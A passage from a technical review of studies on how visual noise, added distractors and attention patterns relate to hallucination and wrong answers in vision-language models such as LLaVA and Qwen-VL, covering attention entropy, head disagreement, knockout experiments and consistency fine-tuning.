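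The same appendix gives a more basic reason to doubt that clutter attracts attention. Ge and colleagues treat each attention weight as the product of two factors, one for visual noise in the image and one for relevance to the question. They estimate the noise factor from the attention map under a generic instruction, which gives the model nothing particular to find. If clutter strongly attracted attention, this map should peak on the clutter, but on average it was nearly flat, with a gap of 0.15 from an even spread. That is equivalent to even attention over 86% of the image, compared with 44% under the actual question. Ge and colleagues take the flatness as support for their method, but it also implies that the noise factor was nearly flat. They acknowledge that the map may be less even for highly complex images, which matter most here.

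Attention sinks probably don't cause the pattern in this model. With 1,024 tokens, a single sink holding more than about 5% of the weight would push the gap above 0.15 even if the rest were spread evenly.

### Disagreement between heads, and fading attention

*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares real and invented objects in captions for a random sample of MSCOCO photographs, mainly using LLaVA-1.5-7B. It uses "distraction" in a different sense, and the "blur" in its title is a metaphor. The study doesn't relate attention to noise or clutter in the image.

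Li, Liu and colleagues found that hallucinated words had higher attention entropy on average (p < 0.01). For example, the model's attention was concentrated on the object when it wrote "computer" for a computer in the photograph, but spread across the image when it wrote "potted plant" for a plant that was not there. The study did not rescale the attention weights on the image to sum to 1, so words generated with less total attention to the image will tend to have lower entropy scores. It also found that the model usually gave the image less attention when it hallucinated, so the lack of rescaling probably understates the difference.

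The distribution of attention entropy for hallucinated words had two peaks, which suggests that these words don't all come with the same pattern of attention. We should also expect dispersed attention when a model hallucinates a potted plant, whatever caused the error, because the image contains no potted plant to attend to.

The map in this comparison is an average over heads, so it can look dispersed for two reasons. Each head may spread its attention widely, or each may focus sharply on a different place. Li, Liu and colleagues measure the disagreement between heads separately:

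$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{h=1}^{K}\sum_j p_{h,j}\,\ln\frac{p_{h,j}}{\bar p_j}$$

Here $K$ is the number of heads, $p_{h,j}$ is the rescaled weight that head $h$ gives visual token $j$, and $\bar p_j$ is the average over heads. The entropy of the average map equals the average entropy of the heads plus $D$. Suppose one head puts all its weight on a kite and another on a tree. Each head has an entropy of 0, but their average map has an entropy of 0.69, all of it from disagreement. If both heads split their weight evenly between the kite and the tree, the average map is the same but the disagreement is 0.

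The researchers ranked the words by disagreement averaged over layers and divided them into groups. Groups with more disagreement contained more hallucinated words, and the model's next-word predictions in these groups were less certain for both real and hallucinated objects. Disagreement may therefore indicate uncertainty from any source. *SAKED* (2026) reports a similar contrast within a single layer, where the heads responded to the image more consistently for a real "bus" than for hallucinated "people". Neither comparison shows whether the uncertainty caused the disagreement or resulted from it.

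Li, Liu and colleagues also found that the total attention weight on the visual tokens, averaged over layers, fell as a caption went on in every model they tested. Hallucinated words were more common late in the caption, and the 30% of words with the lowest totals had a markedly higher rate of hallucination than the rest.

Some of this fading occurs simply because the number of text tokens grows. If attention were spread evenly over 576 visual tokens and 60 text tokens, adding 200 text tokens would lower the image's share from 91% to 69%. Position in the caption may also be a confounder, because a model may mention the obvious objects first and guess later. Comparing real and hallucinated words at the same position would help separate the two explanations.

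To support the claim that disagreement causes hallucination, the paper includes a theorem that bounds how easily a class of models can fit random labels (its Rademacher complexity). The bound is lowest when every head has the same value of $a_h$, which is a product of limits on the sizes of the head's weight matrices. Equal values do not imply agreement, since two heads can have the same $a_h$ and attend to opposite corners of an image. The weight matrices are also fixed after training, so $a_h$ cannot explain why a model hallucinates on one photograph and not on the next.

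AFIP, a method proposed by Li, Liu and colleagues, raises the scores of image tokens to which the most responsive heads react strongly, penalises variation between those heads, and adds back some of the attention from earlier words. With AFIP, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that contained an invented object fell from 55.4% to 16.8%, and the average over five models fell from 46.9% to 17.5%. LLaVA-1.5-7B's gain on POPE was much smaller, from 84.9% to 87.1% accuracy.

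These gains are hard to attribute to better agreement between heads. AFIP adds an average of absolute values to the scores, so apart from the penalty, this term can only raise attention on the image as a whole. Because the values are absolute, a token with a strongly negative score also gets a boost, even though the heads gave it little attention. The main comparison reports the captions' precision but not their recall, so some of the reduction in hallucination could come from captions that mention fewer objects.

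### Do late layers drift back to noise?

In *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose that a model hallucinates when its attention reaches the right region in the middle layers but returns in the deep layers to "initial visual noise from early layers".

The study tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 100 MSCOCO images. It classified a head as visually sensitive if its attention to the image was more than one standard deviation above its layer's average, and as insensitive if it was far below that average. It then correlated every layer's attention map with two reference maps, one from the insensitive heads in the first layer and one from the sensitive heads in the middle layers. In the final layers, the correlation with the middle-layer map fell and the correlation with the first-layer map rose.

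The "noise" here is an attention pattern. Yang and colleagues did not measure pixel noise or clutter, or test whether noisier images produce more drift. The drift also does not always scatter attention, since some deep layers had lower entropy than the middle ones. A few tokens can also dominate a correlation of this kind. If one of 576 tokens holds 10% of the weight in both maps, and the other weights are unrelated and have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, the correlation is still about 0.87. The rise in correlation could therefore come from a few background tokens that attract attention in both maps.

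More importantly, this analysis doesn't compare right answers with wrong ones. It averages over all 100 images, so the drift may be just as strong when the model describes an image correctly. *SAGE* found that early and late layers produce nearly the same map whatever the prompt, which is consistent with the drift but suggests that it is a general feature of the model. By the final layers, the model may have finished taking information from the relevant region.

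*FADE* (2026) does compare correct and hallucinated answers, but it tracks the probability of the correct answer across layers, not attention. It applies the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial version of POPE. When the model answered correctly, this probability stayed high across layers. When it hallucinated, the probability started high and then fell in later layers, with the critical change around layers 16 to 22. The low final probability is expected for a wrong answer, but the high earlier value suggests that the model lost a correct answer along the way. This could happen without any drift in attention, and the title of *FADE* names language priors as the problem.

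Other studies do not find that late layers lose their focus. Ge and colleagues found that average attention entropy fell steadily with depth, although it varied more between images in the deeper layers. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that layers 16 to 26 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Yang and colleagues also studied, concentrated on the evidence. Those layers make up much of the model's second half. Song (2026) reports in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* that irrelevant regions kept high attention across layers while attention to regions that match the text gradually increased. Some models in that study reactivated visual signals shortly before producing the answer. These results are compatible with drift in the last few layers of some models, but they make a general return to early noise unlikely.

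AFIP reduced hallucination more when applied to the middle layers than to the late layers, which suggests that late drift is not the main cause. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, applying it only to layers 5–18 reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 55.4% to 23.7%, while applying it only to layers 18–32 reduced the share to 36.7%. The middle layers also had the larger effect in the other three models given this test.

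Yang and colleagues propose an intervention in the deep layers that multiplies the weights of tokens that stand out in the middle map by 15 and cuts the weights of those that stand out in the first-layer map by 90%. On the random version of POPE, suppressing the first-layer pattern alone raised accuracy from 86.8% to 87.1%, or about nine of 3,000 questions. Making both changes raised it to 88.3%, and reversing both lowered it to 86.2%. The reversal shows that the direction of the change matters, but the effect of suppressing the supposed noise on POPE is smaller than the known rate of label errors. The gain was much larger on questions about existence, count, position and colour from the benchmark MME, where suppressing the first-layer pattern alone raised the score from 515 to 644 out of 800.

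### Pixel noise

Leng, Zhang and colleagues showed how pixel noise affects hallucination in the 2023 paper that introduced visual contrastive decoding. They gradually added random noise to images and tracked the probabilities of possible answers. For a picture of fruit that included a black banana, "black" became less likely as the noise increased, while the usual colours, "yellow" and "green", became more likely. The model relied more on its language priors as the visual evidence disappeared.

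Visual contrastive decoding turns this weakness into a correction. The model processes the original image and a noised copy, and the method subtracts part of the second result from the first:

$$\text{score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid \text{original}) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid \text{noised})$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for the word $y$ before softmax, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the original image gives "yellow" a score of 2.2 and "black" a score of 2.0, so the model would wrongly answer "yellow". With the noised image, the scores are 2.4 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected scores are 2.0 for "yellow" and 3.5 for "black", so the model answers correctly. The method penalises "yellow" because its score is high even when the fruit is barely visible.

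This could all happen without a shift in attention, since the noise degrades the image of the banana itself. The experiment measured the model's answers, not its attention, so it supports the claim that pixel noise increases reliance on language priors but doesn't show whether attention plays any part.

Visual contrastive decoding has had mixed results as a correction. Li, Liu and colleagues compared it with ordinary decoding on five models and found that it raised the average share of captions with an invented object from 46.9% to 51.0%. It lowered the share slightly for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 55.4% to 54.6%, but raised it for Qwen-VL from 28.2% to 45.4%. These tests come from researchers with a competing method. Even if their results are right, noise may still strengthen language priors, and the correction may fail because subtracting the result for the noised image can also remove correct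 information that both images share.

Some pixel noise even reduces hallucination. Adversarial attacks normally search for small changes to an image that make a model fail. *Poison as Cure* (2025) uses the same techniques to find noise that makes a model's answer depend more on the image and less on the model's priors, and reports fewer object hallucinations in eight models. Because the search selects noise for this effect, the result isn't evidence that ordinary blur or speckle helps. It does show that the amount of noise in an image doesn't reliably predict whether a model will hallucinate, because the pattern of the noise can matter more.

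## How do added distractors change an answer?

If a model makes more errors on busy photographs than on plain ones, the cause could be clutter or something else, such as smaller print. Adding a distractor to an image and repeating the question removes most of this doubt, because the target object, the wording and the correct answer stay the same. If accuracy falls across many such pairs, adding the distractor must be the cause.

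The harm need not come from misdirected attention, though. A distractor may also lengthen the model's input or make the question ambiguous.

### Objects added to a single image

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) apply this design on a large scale in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*. Their benchmark, Idis (Images with distractors), has more than 277,000 samples. One part, Idis-perception, starts from 4,050 photographs that each show one prominent object from one of nine classes, such as dog, fish or vehicle. An image generator adds one to four objects, and human checkers reject edits that hide or change the original object. In a photograph of a bird, a birdcage is an "aligned" distractor because it suggests the correct class. A tyre is "conflicting" because it suggests another class, and a television is "irrelevant". The other part, Idis-math, adds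 figures beside the diagram of a mathematics problem without changing the diagram.

The researchers tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before they answer. On the photographs, accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose. Conflicting objects lowered it most, while aligned ones lowered it little or not at all. On the mathematics problems, the first distractor caused most of the drop in accuracy, and unrelated tables lowered accuracy more than other geometric figures did. When the researchers pasted in cut-out objects at three sizes, accuracy fell from 96.1% with small objects to 94.0% with large ones for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and from 92.9% to 88.3% for R1-OneVision.

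The effect of a distractor's meaning suggests that distractors do more than use up attention. If they only used up attention, a birdcage should hurt about as much as a tyre of the same size. The birdcage may take attention from the bird, as the tyre does, but also contribute information that points to the right answer.

Some errors may come from how the question is worded, since it asks for the class that "best describes the main object in the image". In one example, the photograph shows a ray and the distractor is a tyre. Qwen3-VL mistook the ray for a sea slug, judged the tyre more prominent and answered "Vehicle". This counts as an error on the benchmark, but it is hardly a hallucination, because the tyre is in the image. Bae and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned models not to assume that the most dominant object is the main one. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points,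 so if the models followed the instruction, ambiguity probably explains only a small part of the loss.

The original photographs are also smaller than the edited ones, at 224 pixels wide rather than 1,024. Qwen3-VL was less accurate at low resolution, so comparing no distractors with one may understate the harm. Comparisons between one distractor and four, or between a birdcage and a tyre, do not have this problem.

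Adding visual distractors lowered accuracy without lengthening the reasoning. On the photographs, Qwen3-VL wrote an average of 397 tokens with one distractor and 361 with four. On the mathematics problems, by contrast, increasing the number of irrelevant sentences in the question from one to four lengthened the reasoning from 2,558 to 3,181 words, and much of the added text discussed those sentences.

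Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report smaller effects on a more varied set of images in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* They added a true but irrelevant detail to each of 506 images, including charts, mathematical figures and everyday scenes. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 73.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 81.6% to 78.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct it fell from 84.8% to 83.6%, a net loss of about six questions. GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its correct ones. We would expect this difference if the distractor caused the errors, but a model that cannot find the evidence may also discuss whatever else is in the image.

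### Attention while the model reasons

Bae and colleagues measured how much attention Qwen3-VL gave the image while it worked on the mathematics problems. They averaged over all the tokens it generated, and over all layers and heads:

| Visual distractors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the image | 0.96% | 2.04% | 1.65% | 1.75% | 1.76% |
| Image's share of all tokens | 8.84% | 13.31% | 13.30% | 13.31% | 13.18% |

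The first distractor doubled the attention on the image, and further ones did not increase it. The researchers attribute the increase largely to the canvas, which was enlarged to fit the distractors and then stayed the same size. A rough calculation suggests that the larger canvas explains about half of the increase, since the total would have risen to about 1.5% if the new visual tokens had attracted as much attention on average as the old ones. The later drop from 2.04% to 1.65% may be noise, because the standard errors are as large as 0.25 points.

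These totals cannot show whether distractors drew attention away from the diagram, because they combine attention to both. The image's total could stay at 1.7% while a growing share of it went to the distractors.

The models' written reasoning gives a better idea of what they took from the image. Another language model extracted the visual attributes in each piece of reasoning, such as "long tail", and assigned each one to the target or a distractor. When a photograph had more distractors, the reasoning mentioned about as many attributes, but more of them belonged to distractors. Qwen3-VL's accuracy was above 97% when less than a fifth of the attributes belonged to distractors, and close to zero when more than half did.

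This correlation could run in either direction, because a model already headed for the answer "Vehicle" would tend to write about tyres. To test this, the researchers let the model finish its reasoning and then blocked attention from the final answer to selected words in that reasoning, across all layers and heads. Accuracy rose when they blocked words about distractors and fell when they blocked words about the target. A general disturbance of the model cannot explain these opposite effects, so the answer must depend on what the model has written. The test blocked attention only to text, so it does not show how attention to the image led the model to write those words. It also blocked only direct connections, and other words may already carry the same information.

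### Unrelated pictures in science questions

*Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compares distracting images with distracting text. Its benchmark, I-ScienceQA, contains 8,100 modified school science questions. The modifications add an unrelated image to a question that had none, insert one beside the original image, add an irrelevant hint, or insert irrelevant text into an existing hint.

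| Model | Image inserted beside the original | Irrelevant hint added |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 68.8% → 66.4% | 69.7% → 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.2% → 84.8% | 85.9% → 79.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 96.9% → 94.2% | 94.8% → 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% → 78.6% | 89.5% → 87.5% |

The 6.6-point gain for Qwen2.5-VL is odd, since an unrelated picture contains nothing that could help. MM-Eureka, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL, gained the same amount. The change in accuracy here therefore reflects more than distraction. Adding a second image may have raised accuracy by changing how this family of models handles the prompt or formats its answer.

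Liu and colleagues conclude that text generally distracts models more than images do, but results on their second benchmark suggest the opposite. That benchmark applies the same modifications to RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world photographs. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 62.1% with extra text and to 57.0% with an extra image. LLaVA's accuracy also fell more with the image. Science questions may depend less on the picture, so a second picture would interfere less. InternVL2's training data also included ScienceQA, so its high scores may partly reflect memorization.

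An instruction to ignore irrelevant information had mixed effects. It raised the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL from 63.3% to 73.8% on questions with an added image. But this model had also scored 63.3% on the same questions without the image. The added image had not lowered its accuracy, so the instruction must have helped in some way other than recovering lost accuracy.

### Five extra images

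In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trace the effect of distractors from the input to the answer. They use 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. Each question needs one image, and they insert up to five distractor images at random positions. MIMIC supplies its own distractors. For the other benchmarks, they reject any candidate image that could itself support an answer. They check this with image annotations where possible and otherwise with a vision-language model.

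Each question is asked several times, with the options rotated so that the correct answer appears once in every position. Mean accuracy averages over these rotations, while circular accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gets every rotation right. A model that gets three of a question's four rotations right scores 0.75 for mean accuracy and 0 for circular accuracy on that question.

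Averaged over three models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B), mean accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one distractor image and by 13.3 points with five. With black images of the same size, which add equally many visual tokens, the losses were only 0.9 and 3.2 points. About three-quarters of the damage from five distractors therefore depends on what the images show. The results for Qwen2.5-VL vary a good deal by benchmark:

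| Benchmark (mean accuracy) | Questions | No extra images | Five black images | Five distractors | Five distractors, right image named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (sizes of rendered shapes) | 3,554 | 87.7% | 86.0% | 67.7% | 79.3% |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth, position) | 2,560 | 78.3% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
| MIMIC (counting) | 1,500 | 74.6% | 70.6% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| What'sUp (position) | 820 | 97.1% | 94.5% | 74.1% | 85.5% |
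| BLINK (basic perception) | 618 | 64.8% | 63.7% | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| Average of the five | | 80.5% | 78.1% | 67.4% | 69.7% |

MIMIC is an exception, because black images caused most of the loss there. This may explain a disagreement with Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026), who introduced MIMIC in *More Images, More Problems?* and attributed most failures with several images to the length of the input. They found that counting improved when they averaged neighbouring visual tokens, which made the input four to eight times shorter, but not when they reduced the detail in the images without shortening the input. Their conclusion may hold for counting but not for the other tasks.

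The last column of the table shows results when the prompt names the relevant image and tells the model to ignore the rest. This tests whether the model errs because it uses the wrong image. On average, the instruction recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points that Qwen2.5-VL had lost. Huynh and colleagues infer that distractors interfere even after the model has identified the right image. When asked to pick the relevant image out of six, Qwen2.5-VL was right 82% to 99% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

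But the average combines two opposite results. Naming the image recovered 58% of the loss on CLEVR and 50% on What'sUp, but lowered accuracy on the other three benchmarks. Knowing the right image seems unlikely to hurt, but the prompt that names it also words the answer instruction differently, and that change may have lowered accuracy. The researchers did not test this prompt without distractors. On CV-Bench with a single distractor, switching to it cut circular accuracy from 68.6% to 41.7%, a far larger drop than the distractor itself had caused. The benefit of naming the image is therefore probably larger than 2.3 points.

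Another comparison avoids this problem. The model first chose an image, then the researchers deleted the others and asked the question with the original prompt. When the model had chosen correctly, accuracy returned to its level without distractors. On CLEVR, where the choice was almost always right, accuracy was 87.1% after deletion, compared with 79.3% when the distractors stayed and the prompt named the right image. So some interference remains after selection, even if the average overstates it.

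LLaVA-OneVision's main problem was selecting the right image. With five distractors, it did so only 26% to 34% of the time, against a chance level of 17%. With three distractors, it was strongly biased toward the second image in the sequence.

### Where attention goes in Qwen2.5-VL

The answer position, the last token of the prompt, gave more than 90% of its attention to text, and around layer 14 it attended strongly to the question. The question's own tokens gave the images about 10% to 15% of their attention. Adding distractors barely changed this total, but the relevant image's share of it, averaged over layers, fell from 57–66% with one distractor to 23–39% with five, depending on the benchmark.

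The relevant image's share of attention fell because there were more images to divide the attention between, which does not necessarily mean that attention was misdirected. A relevant patch loses share in the same way when its score stays the same while other patches join the calculation. The relevant image still received more attention than each individual distractor. It received 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as the distractor when there was one, and 1.5 to 3.2 times as much as the average distractor when there were five. These figures are averages over sampled questions, so they do not show whether attention was more diluted when the model answered wrongly.

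### Blocking the routes one at a time

Huynh and colleagues then used attention knockout to find which connections carry the interference. Without distractors, Qwen2.5-VL answered 6,441 of the questions correctly in every rotation. With five distractors, 4,118 of these answers stayed correct and 2,323 did not. A useful knockout should correct the wrong answers without changing the right ones. The main experiments block connections in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28, counting from zero.

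Blocking all information flow from the distractor images to the rest of the input serves as the reference point for comparison. It corrected 56% of the wrong answers and made 5% of the correct ones wrong.

Next, the researchers blocked only the connections from distractors to the text after the images, which includes the question, the options and the answer position. The images could still exchange information with each other. This block repaired 47% of the broken answers, and the damage was again 5%. Of the answers it repaired, 92% also recovered under the full block.

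Distractor information could reach the answer position directly or through other text tokens. Blocking only the direct route repaired 3%, so most of the interference in these layers goes through other text tokens. The experiment does not separate the role of the question from that of the options and instructions.

Finally, they tested a mask from Das and colleagues that stops every image from drawing on anything before it. It repaired 10% of the broken answers and damaged 57% of the sound ones. In approximate counts, the four knockouts compare as follows:

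| Connections blocked in layers 9–17 | Broken answers repaired (of 2,323) | Sound answers damaged (of 4,118) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From distractors to everything else | 1,300 | 210 | +1,090 |
| From distractors to text | 1,090 | 210 | +880 |
| From distractors to the answer position only | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| From all earlier tokens to each image | 230 | 2,350 | −2,120 |

The poor result in the last row is weak evidence about the exchange of information between images. The full block also stops distractors from reaching the relevant image, yet it damaged only 5% of the sound answers, so most of the harm must come from something that only the mask blocks. This is probably the start of the prompt, which contains the attention sink. Image tokens that are cut off from the sink have to put the attention they would have given it elsewhere. Das and colleagues also designed the mask for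 fine-tuning, so that the model could adapt to it, and recommend it for the deeper layers.

In the early layers, the exchange between images matters more than the distractors' route to text. In layers 0 to 8, masking the exchange between images repaired 29% of the broken answers, and blocking the distractors' route to text repaired 19%. In layers 18 to 27, no knockout repaired more than 7%. Even blocking all flow from the distractors in every layer repaired 76%. Some of the remaining failures may come from the length of the input, because the distractors still take up positions in the sequence.

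A distractor image's content can reach the answer only through attention, because the encoder processes separate images separately and attention is the only step in which the language model moves information between tokens. The new finding from the knockouts is that this content mostly enters the text in the middle layers. Blocking a distractor keeps its content out, but softmax also redistributes the freed weight to the remaining tokens, including those of the relevant image. The repairs could come from either change, so they do not show that the model had given the relevant image too little attention.

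The experiment limits how far this result extends. It tests the knockouts on only one model, which has 7 billion parameters. Separate images also don't fully reproduce the effects of clutter, because an extra object within a photograph can change the target's tokens in the encoder, before the knockouts could act. The experiment also counts wrong answers, which need not be hallucinations. A multiple-choice question forces the model to pick something, and an answer counts as broken if the model fails on a single rotation. Some answers are also unstable. On CLEVR, the distractors broke 1,331 answers but also corrected about 110 wrong ones.

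### Training the model to give the same answer

Knockouts work only if someone already knows which images are distractors. As a practical alternative, Huynh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to give the same answer with and without them. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) had used a similar penalty for inconsistent answers to original and altered inputs in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*. In the newer version, the loss for each question is

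$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{N \in \{1,2,4,8\}} \text{KL}\left(p_0 \,\|\, p_N\right)$$

The first term, cross-entropy, is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the model gives the correct option a higher probability. In the second term, $p_0$ is the model's probability distribution over the options without distractors, $p_N$ is the distribution with $N$ distractors, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The training procedure treats $p_0$ as fixed, so the penalty only pulls $p_N$ towards $p_0$.

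Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 without distractors, and the first option is correct. With distractors, the probabilities might become 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, or 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The cross-entropy with distractors is 0.92 in both cases because it depends only on the correct option. The divergence is 0.18 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, where one wrong option becomes as probable as the correct one.

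The researchers trained on 12,708 questions from other datasets and kept the image encoder frozen, so any improvement had to come from how the language model used the visual tokens. As a control, they trained a second model on the same data, distractors included, without the consistency penalty. Average circular accuracy on the five benchmarks was as follows, with $\lambda = 1$ for the consistency model:

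| Model | No distractors | One | Five | Loss from five distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.7% | 64.9% | 51.4% | 19.3 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.0% | 69.0% | 64.1% | 7.9 points |
| Fine-tuning with the consistency penalty | 74.8% | 71.7% | 67.0% | 7.8 points |

With five distractors, the consistency model scored almost 16 points higher than the original, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same images gained nearly 13. The consistency penalty added about three points at every distractor count, including zero, so five distractors caused the same loss with or without the penalty. The penalty seems to have improved the model's answers generally without making them more resistant to distractors.

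Nearly two-thirds of the consistency penalty's average advantage over ordinary fine-tuning came from one benchmark, MIMIC. Averaged over one to five distractors, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on MIMIC from 64.1% to 56.4%, while the consistency model reached 65.8%. Plausibly, ordinary fine-tuning eroded the model's ability to count and the penalty protected it. On CV-Bench, the consistency model did slightly worse than the control.

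The consistency model also scored 15 to 17 points higher than the original when the prompt named the relevant image. Huynh and colleagues take this as evidence that training reduced interference, not just errors in selecting the relevant image. But with one distractor, the gain was 16.1 points under this prompt and 6.8 under the normal one. The original model handled the naming prompt badly, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to handle its wording.

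Both kinds of training changed the model's attention, though neither set a target for it. Attention from the question's tokens shifted from the distractors to the relevant image, mainly in layers 9 to 17, where blocking distractors had corrected the most answers. The shift was largest on CLEVR and What'sUp, which also had the largest gains in accuracy. It appeared in both models, so it came from training on images with distractors and not from the consistency penalty. It is still unknown whether the shift caused the gains. This could be tested by restoring the original attention weights in the fine-tuned model and checking whether the old mistakes return.

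## Do models attend to the wrong region when they answer wrongly?

If misdirected attention caused most wrong answers, models should attend clearly less to the relevant region when they answer wrongly than when they answer correctly. Several studies have found little or no difference. They usually conclude that models attend to the relevant region but misinterpret it or fail to use it. That explanation fits some errors well, but the similar attention levels are weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

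### Small text

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues began by observing that models struggle with small details. They grouped TextVQA questions by the size of the box around the text containing the answer. LLaVA-1.5 answered 50.7% of the questions correctly when the box covered at least 5% of the image, but only 39.4% when it covered less than 0.5%. For BLIP-2, which was not trained on TextVQA, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 12.1%. The models may have failed to find the small text, or they may have found it but been unable to read it.

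To separate these explanations, the researchers measured the attention ratio in BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL. This ratio compares relative attention inside the answer's box with the average for boxes of the same size. The average ratio was well above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. If the models had failed to find the text, the ratio should have been lower for wrong answers. The researchers infer that the models locate small details but fail to perceive them. Some of the mistakes support this. For example, BLIP-2 read "moma" as "ama", which it could hardly have done without using the right part of the image.

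Resolution alone could explain wrong answers about the smallest text. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels, so a box that covers 0.5% of the image has the area of a square 24 pixels wide, or about three visual tokens. A whole word in that space may be illegible before the image reaches the language model. If so, no change in attention would recover the letters.

However, the comparison of right and wrong answers is flawed because the highest possible attention ratio depends on box size. The maximum is roughly 20 for a box that covers 5% of the image and 200 for one that covers 0.5%. Wrong answers more often involve small boxes, so their average ratio could match that of right answers even if the models were worse at locating the text when they answered wrongly. Comparing answers for boxes of similar size would fix this, but the published averages combine all sizes.

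### Attention by layer and model family

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison with more varied images. They used VisualCoT, a collection of questions about text in photographs, scanned documents, receipts and infographics, for which people drew boxes around the evidence. For each layer, the researchers averaged attention over heads and compared evidence patches with all other patches, separately for right and wrong answers. In the deeper layers of all six models they measured, evidence patches received more attention than the others even when the answer was wrong.

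The layers that locate evidence best differ by model family. The table shows the AUROC, the chance that an evidence patch outranks another patch, for 100 TextVQA examples:

| Model | Average of all layers | Average of the best layers | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 14, 15, 17 and 19 of 32 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.86 | 0.92 | 13 to 16 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.80 | 0.89 | 18, 22 and 24 of 28 |
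| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.73 | 0.88 | seven between 49 and 56 of 64 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 17, 19, 21 and 23 of 34 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.69 | 0.85 | seven between 35 and 58 of 62 |

The best layers are near the middle in LLaVA and near the output in Qwen, while in Gemma they recur every few layers. Their scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the layers for their performance on the same examples. The scores also combine results from right and wrong answers.

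Models located evidence less well in infographics than in photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B's AUROC, averaged over the second half of the layers, fell from 0.88 on TextVQA to 0.72 on infographics, and Gemma-3-4B's fell from 0.68 to 0.62. Dense pages may make the evidence harder to find, but the questions and boxes also differ between the two collections.

Liu, Chen and colleagues compare right and wrong answers using curves, but do not report how often a model attended to the relevant region and still answered wrongly. The number of wrong answers may also be small. The models' baseline accuracies are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the researchers tested 128 questions per task. If the attention analysis used the same questions, the curve for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers on TextVQA averages only 18 answers. Some of the errors are also not hallucinations. The prompt allowed the model to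 reply that the image did not contain the answer, and one of the three example errors is a refusal of this kind.

The researchers propose two causes, based on earlier work rather than their own tests. One is that text dominates because these models combine a large language model with a small image encoder. In one example, a model wrongly connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", two terms that probably occur together often in its training text. They draw the other cause from an analogy with language models that receive retrieved documents but fail to use the facts in them. Those models do worse when the documents contain more irrelevant material. If the analogy holds, visual noise could make evidence harder to use and so cause errors even after attention has found it.

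In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in newer models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They rendered the text passages of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, as page images. In the first half of the layers, image patches containing the evidence received no more attention than other patches. From the middle layers on, they received much more, whether or not the answer was correct. The evidence received slightly less attention when the answer was wrong, most visibly in the two GLM models.

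Zeng and colleagues conclude that locating the evidence is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer. Their curves do not establish that it is necessary, because they show averages, and some correct answers could still have come with poorly directed attention. HotpotQA questions also typically require combining facts from two passages, so a model can read both correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

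### What the averages can hide

A small gap between the average attention ratios for right and wrong answers can hide many failures to find the evidence. Suppose the ratio is 3 whenever a model finds the text and 1 whenever it does not. If the model finds the text in 90% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, the averages are 2.8 and 2.5, which would look similar on a graph. But the model would have missed the text in a quarter of its wrong answers. If half of all answers were wrong, the model would be wrong 71% of the time when it missed the text and 45% of the time when it found it.

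Attention can also favour the evidence too weakly to produce the right answer. An AUROC of 0.92 means that, on average, 8% of the non-evidence patches receive more attention than an evidence patch. In LLaVA-1.5, that is about 45 patches. Some of these may be attention sinks, which do little harm, but others could lead the model to the wrong word.

In Huynh and colleagues' experiments with added images, the relevant image received more attention on average than each distractor, yet blocking the distractors corrected nearly half of the broken answers. A model can therefore attend most to the evidence and still answer wrongly because of what else it attends to. TextVQA and the document collections contain few deliberate distractors, so they are poorly suited to finding such errors. HotpotQA is a partial exception, because its pages include passages that do not support the answer.

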